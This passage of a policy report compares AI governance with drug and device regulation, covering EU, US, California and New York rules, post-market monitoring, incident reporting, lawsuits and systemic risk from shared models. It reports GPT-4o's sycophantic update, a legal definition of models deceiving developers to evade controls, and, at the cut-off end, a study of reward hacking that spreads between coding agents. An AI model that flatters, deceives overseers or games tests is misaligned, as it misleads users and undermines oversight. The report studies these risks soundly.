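The results go to the board, and the accord does not require the company to send them to the government or to delay a release if the auditor is dissatisfied. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that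 Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

Outside auditors could still be useful. If they work to a common standard, Congress could later make their audits mandatory and give a regulator access to the findings. The accord mentions the possibility of future laws.

### The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act makes testing compulsory. It requires documentation for all general-purpose models and has a stricter tier for those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. A model is presumed to belong in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add a model below the threshold, for example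 because of its abilities or number of users.

Developers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply. Under the chapter on safety and security, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The company sets out in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests the model, usually with the help of outside evaluators. By the time it puts the model on the market, it must report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In some cases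 it may submit the full report up to 15 working days later.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

The EU's AI Office receives much more information than American officials can demand, but the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and can release the model without waiting for a reply. In that respect the AI Act is weaker than the American drug law of 1938, which gave the FDA a set period to object.

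The Commission can intervene later. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own tests on a model, ordering the developer to reduce a risk, and restricting or recalling the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

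The Commission could therefore do to a model what Lutnick did to Fable. But it would have to give the company a hearing and state its reasons, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The Commission still could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for and address catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they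 use internally.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. But the state cannot block a model, and it does not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company whose framework promised little would comply by following it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was not approval regulation, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and could have been penalised for getting it wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up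 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws could be short-lived. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Why laws count training operations

The EU, California and New York all use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover. The AI Now Institute's report describes such thresholds in operations per second, but that is a measure of a computer's speed. The laws count the total number of operations in the whole training run. For a typical language model, a rule of thumb gives this total:

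operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Models learn from pieces of text called tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

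Computing speed affects only how long a model takes to reach 10²⁵ training operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips take about 29 days and 1,000 chips take about 290 days, but the law treats both models the same.

Lawmakers like to use training computation as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It is also a single number that leaves little room for argument. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and university researchers. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so the measure is at least roughly related to the danger.

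Computation becomes a worse measure of a model's ability as training methods improve. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that developers need a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the third year. An equally capable model would then fall outside California's law after one year and the EU's presumption after three. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more models that are far from the frontier will pass the thresholds. The Commission can adjust the EU's figure without a new law, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

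The thresholds also exclude the computation a model uses when it answers. Many models do better on hard problems when they have more time to reason, so the same model can be more dangerous when someone uses more computation on each attempt. The thresholds don't account for safeguards either. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and would count as about equal, though Anthropic considered one safe for the public and the other suitable only for selected partners.

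The American order avoids these problems by having the NSA measure hacking ability directly. But the NSA can do this only after a model exists, and only for one hazard. It makes sense to combine the two methods, using computation to decide which developers must test their models and the test results to decide what happens next.

| Scheme | Models covered | Must the developer test? | Who sees the results | Who can say no |
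|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | No | The government, if the developer takes part | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Export controls, as used on Fable 5 (US) | Any that the Commerce Department names in a letter | No | The government, in private talks | The Commerce Department, by requiring a licence for foreign access |
| Delay of GPT-5.6 (US) | One model | Not by law, but CAISI tested it | CAISI and other officials | The administration, informally |
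| White House accord (US) | Frontier models of companies that signed | Promised, not legally required | The company's board and its auditors | The company |
| AI Act (EU) | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; others by designation | Yes | The AI Office | The developer at release; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Under a framework that the developer writes | The public and the state, in summary | The developer |
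| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | The public and a state office | The developer |

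## Monitoring, incident reports and recalls at each layer

Most of the schemes for foundation models leave the release decision to the developer, so regulators depend heavily on what they can learn and do after release. The FDA depends on this too, even though it reviews years of trial data before it approves a drug. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 560 new drugs that the agency approved between 2001 and 2019. For 130 of them (23 percent), a safety problem later led to a public communication, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or the drug's withdrawal.

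### The FDA's tools after approval

Much of the FDA's information comes from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. The AI Now Institute calls this passive surveillance, because the agency waits for somebody to notice a problem and report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) compared 37 studies and found that a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported.

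The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so analysts often compare proportions of reports. If 4 percent of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, against 1 percent for other drugs, the ratio of 4 is a reason to investigate. The ratio is not an estimate of the risk, because a news story can prompt many people to file reports.

In active surveillance, the agency itself looks for harm. The FDA's Sentinel system uses records that insurers and hospitals already keep, including bills. The agency sends out a query, and each organisation runs it on its own computers and returns a summary. The agency can then count everyone in those records who took a drug and compare them with similar patients who took another. Sentinel works well for strokes because they lead to hospital bills, but it works badly for harms that people put up with at home.

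The agency can also make a company run a follow-up study. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes requirements, which have the force of law, from commitments, which a company agrees to in writing. If a study reveals a new risk, the usual response is to change the label.

A recall is the strongest remedy. For devices, the term covers corrections as well as removals, so a recall may only require the maker to install a software update.

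### Why leverage falls

Once the FDA approves a drug, the company earns money whether or not it finishes a follow-up study, and a bad result could reduce its sales. The agency also has to justify taking away a medicine that patients already use. Even a willing company may struggle to recruit volunteers, because they might get a placebo in the study when they could get the drug from their doctor.

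*Delays Between Post Marketing Studies and FDA Approvals*, a law firm's summary of research by Moore and Furberg, reports that eight of the 20 new drugs approved in 2008 had an expedited review. Companies had tested the effectiveness of those eight drugs in a median of 104 patients, compared with 580 for drugs under standard review. They were supposed to provide much of the evidence after approval, but by early 2013 they had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies and submitted results for another eight.

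More recent figures are mixed. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. The study counted only trials assigned at approval, and only 59 of the 370 drugs had any. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that of the 316 studies the FDA required in the 2018 fiscal year, companies had fulfilled 112 six years later, and 75 were behind schedule.

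Weak leverage cannot be the whole explanation, because companies had fulfilled 69 of the 100 commitments they made voluntarily that year, about twice the rate for required studies. The required studies may be harder, since some involve children and a few cannot begin until there is a public health emergency.

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to warn or fine companies that neglect required studies, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. Doernberg and colleagues found no clear sign that the powers Congress added that year changed how often the agency acted on safety problems. But when it did act within five years of approval, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

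A regulator can keep more leverage by holding back part of the approval. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The equivalent for AI applications would be an approval that expires unless the maker supplies good results from real use. The company would then have to act to keep its product on sale, rather than the agency having to act to recall it.

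### Monitoring an AI application

If a symptom-checking chatbot tells a stroke patient to wait, a nurse who sees the advice can report it. But the patient may not realise the advice was bad, and the doctor who treats the stroke may not know a chatbot gave it. American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) questions how well MAUDE captures AI problems. A gradual loss of accuracy, for instance, has no specific date to report.

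Active surveillance could work better. The clinic could link the chatbot's advice to hospital records and count the patients who needed urgent care within two days of being told to wait. A single clinic would still learn little. Suppose it has 100 emergencies a month and an update lowers the chatbot's sensitivity from 92 to 90 percent, as in the earlier example. Expected missed emergencies would rise from eight to ten a month, but the old version would have missed ten or more in over a quarter of months by chance.

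If 20 such clinics pooled their results, they would expect 200 missed emergencies a month, instead of 160 with the old version. The old version would miss that many in fewer than one month in 1,000. The clinics would notice the problem within a month or two if they all used the same version and could find out which patients had real emergencies.

Hiring software has no equivalent of Sentinel, because rejecting a good applicant creates no record comparable to the insurance claims Sentinel uses. A regulator would have to either require employers to keep the software's scores and then compare how it ranks different groups, or pay for follow-up studies of rejected applicants.

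Label changes and recalls are easier for software than for pills. The health company can change its chatbot overnight so that it no longer advises pregnant women, without collecting anything from pharmacies. A warning on a screen is less useful, because the people who most need it may be frightened or in pain.

### What recalls of AI devices show

Two studies looked at recalls of the AI devices on the FDA's public list. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined American adverse event reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched devices to the FDA's recall records.

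| | Ren and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 903 | 950 |
| Devices with a recall | 43 (4.8%) | 60 (6.3%), with 182 recalls between them |
| Timing | Median of 458 days after authorisation | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance |
| Link with clinical evidence | Recall rate of 7.8% without a clinical study, 2.6% with one | Odds of a recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation |

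The early recalls suggest that review before sale missed faults that ordinary use revealed quickly. Lee and colleagues put the share of recalls in the first year at about double that for all 510(k) devices. Of the 182 recalls they counted, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

Both studies link missing evidence to recalls, but the link is weaker than it looks in the table. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features, devices missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of other devices, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

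A recall may also be a sign that a company looks carefully for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early. But they may also sell more devices and employ more people to look for faults.

Many recalls were not preceded by a warning in the adverse event databases. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report or notice in either source, though the search relied on device and manufacturer names and may have missed some. The reports that did exist were informative, since 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems had a recall. Such problems can arise when hospitals use a device in circumstances its maker did not expect.

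*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found adverse event reports for 5.2 percent of AI devices and recalls for 5.8 percent, both lower than for comparable devices without AI. These lower rates do not show that AI devices are safer, because their failures may be harder to notice and therefore to report. For example, a nurse can see that a pump has broken, but a tumour that software missed may look like one that nobody could have found.

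### Repeating the original test

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a cheap way to watch medical AI after sale. The health policy group would leave low-risk and predictable devices to the existing safety rules. For devices that adapt to new data but whose basic design is predictable, it recommends periodic revalidation:

1. The manufacturer keeps the test data from the original FDA review.
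2. The current version takes the same test again, and the results must stay within agreed limits.
3. If the device is stable, the intervals between tests grow longer.

Hospitals would not need to see the manufacturer's code, and the manufacturer would not need to see patients' records. Revalidation should catch an update that makes the software worse, but because the test cases stay the same, it will not detect that a clinic's patients have become older or have started using the product differently. The manufacturer must also keep the test cases out of the training data.

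The institute recommends monitoring devices in use if their outputs are unpredictable by design, as those of a chatbot based on a language model would be. Hospitals with the same device would pool anonymous data on errors, safety events and poor outcomes in a registry. This could provide the volume of data that a single clinic lacks.

The scheme would be voluntary. The institute notes that the FDA has limited legal power to order surveillance of devices and lacks the resources to expand it much. The institute expects manufacturers to join because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. But a company that suspects its product is bad has reason to stay out, so participation should be compulsory where regulators let a product on sale early in return for monitoring, as in TEMPO or the UK's staged authorisations.

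### Tracing harm to a foundation model

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), a sequel to the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier study, mainly criticises the lack of information about how people use AI. The AI Now Institute likewise sees a significant gap in information about even where AI systems are in use.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes connecting information about which products use a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. If a fault in one model causes 100 health companies to miss one emergency each, every company may blame bad luck. The model's supplier or a regulator could see the pattern, but only if each incident report names the model and its version.

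The number of incidents means little without knowing how much a model is used. If a model with 500 million users attracts 1,000 complaints and one with 5 million users attracts 100, the second has ten times as many complaints per user. Users are also a poor unit, because one person may ask for a recipe once a month while another talks to the model about suicide every night. A drug regulator can count doses, but there is no agreed equivalent for conversations.

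Many of those conversations are private, and letting a government read them would create another danger. Developers can publish totals instead. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this is about 1.2 million people. The estimate shows how many people have these conversations, but not whether the chatbot helps or harms them.

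Follow-up studies are a promising way to measure harm after release. A developer can give an update to a random half of its users first and compare the two groups, which a drug company cannot easily do once a medicine is on sale. Developers already run such comparisons to see which version people prefer. A regulator could require them to measure harm as well and report the results.

### The GPT-4o update

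On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively. They posted conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) reports that, before release, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions and seemed popular in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their unease. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

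By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The service had 500 million weekly users, and about four days passed between the full release and the reversal. By comparison, Merck withdrew Vioxx more than five years after the FDA approved it.

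This speed is the main advantage of a hosted model, because the developer can change it for everyone at once, including people who never heard about the fault. But the flattery was also unusually easy to notice. If the update had instead made users slightly lonelier over a year, they could not have recognised the change from a few odd conversations, and OpenAI might have kept using that version.

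User ratings would have been a poor way to detect the problem. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this helped cause the flattery. A regulator that monitored user satisfaction might have counted the update as an improvement. The regulator would need an end point that flattery cannot raise, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong.

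OpenAI decided on its own to withdraw the update. It said it would treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release, but no agency had the power to make it do so. Withdrawing an update quickly can also remove evidence, because outsiders can no longer study it. A law could require developers to keep withdrawn versions for several years and give approved researchers access to them.

### Open-weight models after release

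Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model in this way. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99 percent of them deleted it, 1,000 people would still have copies, and any of them could publish it again.

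The developer can release a safer version and warn people about the old one. Careful companies will switch, but criminals have no reason to and may prefer the old version because of its fault.

Recalls still work at the application layer. If the health company had built its chatbot on a faulty open-weight model, a medical regulator could order the company to stop selling the chatbot or to replace the model. Investigators could also examine the exact version of the model without the developer's permission. The harm that recalls can't prevent comes mainly from people who run the model themselves.

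### Duties to report serious incidents

The EU, California and New York have all made incident reports compulsory for some developers. Their deadlines are much shorter than the time most investigations take:

| Rules | Main incidents | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for the most capable models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
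| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk applications | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
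| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

In Europe, a company needs only a reasonable likelihood that its AI caused the harm, not proof, before it reports. This is sensible because proof might take months, and the authorities can compare reports from several companies in the meantime.

California's definition is narrow. A critical safety incident must fit one of four descriptions:

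- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

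The break-ins during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 do not clearly fit any of these, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. They could count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the European code. The GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered a report under either set of rules unless somebody had linked it to a death or serious injury. A change that slightly harms millions of people is not legally an incident, although it may do more total harm than many events that are.

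Little information about what companies have reported is public. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first annual summary, which will contain only anonymized, combined figures, is not due until 2027. European authorities also protect confidential information. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents researchers from looking for patterns. The FDA compromises by publishing device reports without patients' names.

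For now, the public learns about failures mostly from company disclosures, journalists and projects such as the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,000 incidents, largely from news stories. Harms that make good news stories are therefore more likely to come to light. The AI Now Institute points out that enforcement also often starts with news coverage, so people who can attract attention are more likely to get help.

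### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can compensate someone who has been harmed and force a company to hand over internal documents. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

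Causation is hard to prove in the private suits. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself rely heavily on his conversations with ChatGPT. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The logs are much better evidence of what was said than most injured people have, but they cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot.

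Statistics may not settle an individual case either, even if the average effect is known. Suppose that 150 of a million heavy users would kill themselves in a given year anyway, and that a chatbot raises the number to 200. (These figures are invented.) If R is the ratio between the two numbers, the share of deaths that would not have happened without the chatbot is:

(R − 1) / R = (1.33 − 1) / 1.33 ≈ 0.25

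An American civil court normally asks whether the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, the probability for any one death is 25 percent, so all 200 families would lose even though the chatbot caused 50 of the deaths. The probability reaches 50 percent only when the chatbot doubles the risk. Families therefore need evidence about the particular person who died, and some with a good claim will not have it.

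Lawsuits by states can avoid part of this problem. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers has to show that the company's public statements about safety were deceptive, but it generally does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death. Internal test results may be the best evidence of the deception.

When an AI application harms someone, a professional such as a doctor has often made the decision to use it. American courts may shield a device maker from liability if it properly warned the doctor who chose the device. Paragon Health Institute argues that this defence would not apply to complex AI that doctors cannot assess. If courts agree, makers will have a stronger reason to monitor their products, because they could not pass the blame to the hospital.

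Lawsuits are slow compared with the four days OpenAI needed to withdraw its update, and by the time a court rules, the model may have been replaced several times. They work best as a threat that makes companies look for harm earlier. But the threat could also make a company decide it is safer not to collect evidence that a plaintiff might use, so regulators should require monitoring rather than leave it to the company's lawyers.

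## Systemic risk and shared dependence on a few models

Product reviews, incident reports and lawsuits mostly deal with one product at a time. Financial regulators once mostly examined banks one at a time too, and learned in 2008 that a system can collapse even when most of its parts have passed inspection. The AI Now Institute thought that regulation aimed at this danger might suit foundation models, because many products depend on each one.

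### What the term means in finance

In finance, systemic risk means failures so widespread that the system stops making payments and loans. They can come about through three channels:

| Channel | Among banks | Among AI applications |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | One bank fails and cannot repay the others, so they fail too | One AI agent's bad work spreads to agents that build on it |
| Common exposure | Many banks hold the same kind of mortgage bond, and its price falls | Many applications use the same foundation model, and it has a fault |
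| Loss of a service that nobody can replace quickly | The only company that settles certain payments stops working | A model goes offline, and its customers have no substitute ready |

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists all three among the main sources of systemic financial risk, calling them interconnectedness, common exposures and lack of substitutability. Its other two sources, heavy borrowing and the use of short-term deposits to fund long-term loans, come from debt, so they have no obvious equivalent among AI models.

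Banks that each look sound can still fail together. Suppose ten banks each have assets of 100 and debts of 95, and that 40 of each bank's assets are the same kind of mortgage bond. If the bonds lose 10 percent of their value, each bank loses 4 and still has 1 more than it owes. Any one bank would be prudent to sell its bonds before they fall further. But if all ten sell at once, they may push the price down by another 5 percent, which would cost each bank a further 1.8 and make all ten insolvent.

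An inspector who visited each bank separately would have found that it could sell its bonds at about the market price, but the ten banks could not all have done so at once.

After 2008, governments put much more weight on macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable, not only each firm. Regulators look at who owes money to whom and which assets many banks hold. They can also set stricter rules for a bank because its failure would hurt others, even if it is no more likely to fail than its competitors. In the United States, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for threats to the system's stability.

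### Two things that sound similar

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon poses such a risk even if no other system depends on it. An old, mediocre model that runs the appointment software of every hospital in a country could be a systemic risk in the financial sense but fall far below the Act's threshold. The meanings overlap a little, because having many users can also bring a model under the Act's strictest rules.

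A separate worry is that the AI boom endangers the financial system. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If the expected profits do not arrive, lenders could lose a great deal of money even if every model works perfectly, so testing the models would not prevent those losses. Financial trouble could also expose shared dependence on a few models if a developer went bankrupt and its customers lost access to its model.

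The shared-model problem can also arise among banks when they use AI themselves. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic coupling" for the risk that two banks relying on similar AI for lending decisions will make the same mistake at the same time, even if neither owes the other anything.

### Ten applications that fail together

Suppose ten applications each fail on 1 percent of days. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on the same day is:

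0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If every failure comes from one shared foundation model, the probability is 0.01. The first kind of disaster would happen about once in a period 20 million times the age of the universe, and the second would happen three or four times a year.

The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases. A regulator who reviewed the applications one at a time would find the same failure rate in each and could not tell the two cases apart. The applications with the shared model might even seem more reliable, because failures would occur on only 1 percent of days, compared with 9.6 percent if the applications failed independently.

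This difference matters when the applications rely on the same backup. It would matter little if the harm from each failure simply added up, since the average total would be the same. Suppose ten clinics each use a symptom-checking chatbot that advises 300 patients a day, and a regional nurse line can take 600 extra calls a day, enough to cover for two chatbots. If the chatbots fail independently, three or more fail on the same day about once in 24 years. If they share a model, all ten fail together three or four times a year, and each time 2,400 patients go without advice.

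Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the shared model causes half of each chatbot's failures, all ten fail together on about 0.5 percent of days. Even if it causes only one failure in 100, all ten fail together about once in 27 years, vastly more often than they would with a daily probability of 10⁻²⁰.

More generally, suppose that n applications each fail with probability p, and that the correlation between the failures of any two is ρ. The variance of the share that fails on a given day is:

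p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. Adding applications therefore spreads the risk of separate faults but not of shared ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same argument about large groups of AI agents, using illustrative rather than measured figures.

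Sharing a model has advantages too. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that when a developer fixes a fault, every insurer that adopts the corrected version benefits. The shared model may also be better than the alternatives. If it failed on only one day in 1,000, the ten clinics might reasonably prefer it to ten worse models that fail separately. So the case for treating foundation models as a systemic risk depends on how many products share them and how often those products fail in the same way.

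### Concentration and outages

Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) predicts that the cost of developing foundation models will keep the number of providers small, as high costs have in cloud storage. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for public value creation*, reported that ChatGPT received 60 percent of the traffic to the top 50 generative AI websites. That figure is now old, and it measures website visits. A regulator would care more about how many hospitals, banks and power companies have built products on each model.

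Counting suppliers can understate shared dependence. Ten clinics may buy chatbots from ten companies that all use the same foundation model, and the clinics may not know this. But *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* cautions that insurers that share a model will not necessarily make identical decisions, because they have different customers and adapt the model differently. Measures of concentration can therefore identify where failures could coincide, but they don't predict how often that will happen.

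Outages are more direct evidence that many users depend on the same systems. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed monitoring software that caused an outage of more than four hours in ChatGPT and in the API that other companies' applications use. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

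A model can also be withdrawn for legal or commercial reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI, lists the abrupt withdrawal of a widely used model as an event that could affect many businesses at once. The US export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off every Claude Fable 5 customer at once, but the model was only three days old, so few companies can have depended on it. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year might have stopped thousands of products, and a regulator with the power to recall foundation models would have to consider that risk.

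These outages show that one fault can interrupt many applications. They are weaker evidence of how much harm an interruption does, because some customers have backups and others can wait a few hours. An outage is also easy to notice, so a clinic can send its patients to a nurse, whereas a model's wrong answers may go unnoticed for months.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models protects against wrong answers only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with results from public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company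 agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Mistakes that models share can also affect safety testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. A regulator who relied on automated graders would have to check them against answers from people.

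Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with up to 20 employers. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job description. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one employer rejects unfairly has little chance elsewhere if the other employers' models have the same bias.

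According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this worry in 2021 as "algorithmic monoculture". They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each employer separately, yet leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would. The bank that sensibly sells its bonds creates the same kind of problem.

It is hard to measure how alike models are. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same leaderboards and found that most of the apparent correlation disappeared once they accounted for each question's difficulty. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 95 percent of easy questions correctly and 45 percent of hard ones. If half the questions are easy, each model is right 70 percent of the time. From that figure alone, one would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 58 percent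 of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). The actual figure would be about 70 percent, because both models do worse on the same questions.

Jo and colleagues also found that the method can miss correlation. When they examined only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the correlation looked like noise. With no other models for comparison, the method treated any question that they all got wrong as a hard question. The correlation appeared when Jo and colleagues added models from other companies. They therefore could not tell whether the models on one leaderboard are nearly independent or so similar that the method fails to detect the correlation.

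The reason two chatbots give the same bad advice matters to a regulator, though not to the patient, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a fault in their training data, a model trained on different data might help. If the question is hard, a model from another supplier is unlikely to help much, and a doctor should probably answer it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures are weak evidence that the models make similar forecasts, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 100 percent would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened.

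Experiments on behaviour avoid some of these difficulties. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about accuracy, and suggests that having more providers may not be enough to prevent correlated behaviour. It is not yet known whether this holds outside finance. The proposed remedy is to audit models in groups as well as individually, which applies macroprudential reasoning to AI.

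### Cheating that spreads between agents

Contagion requires one system to affect another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with AI agents that solved programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

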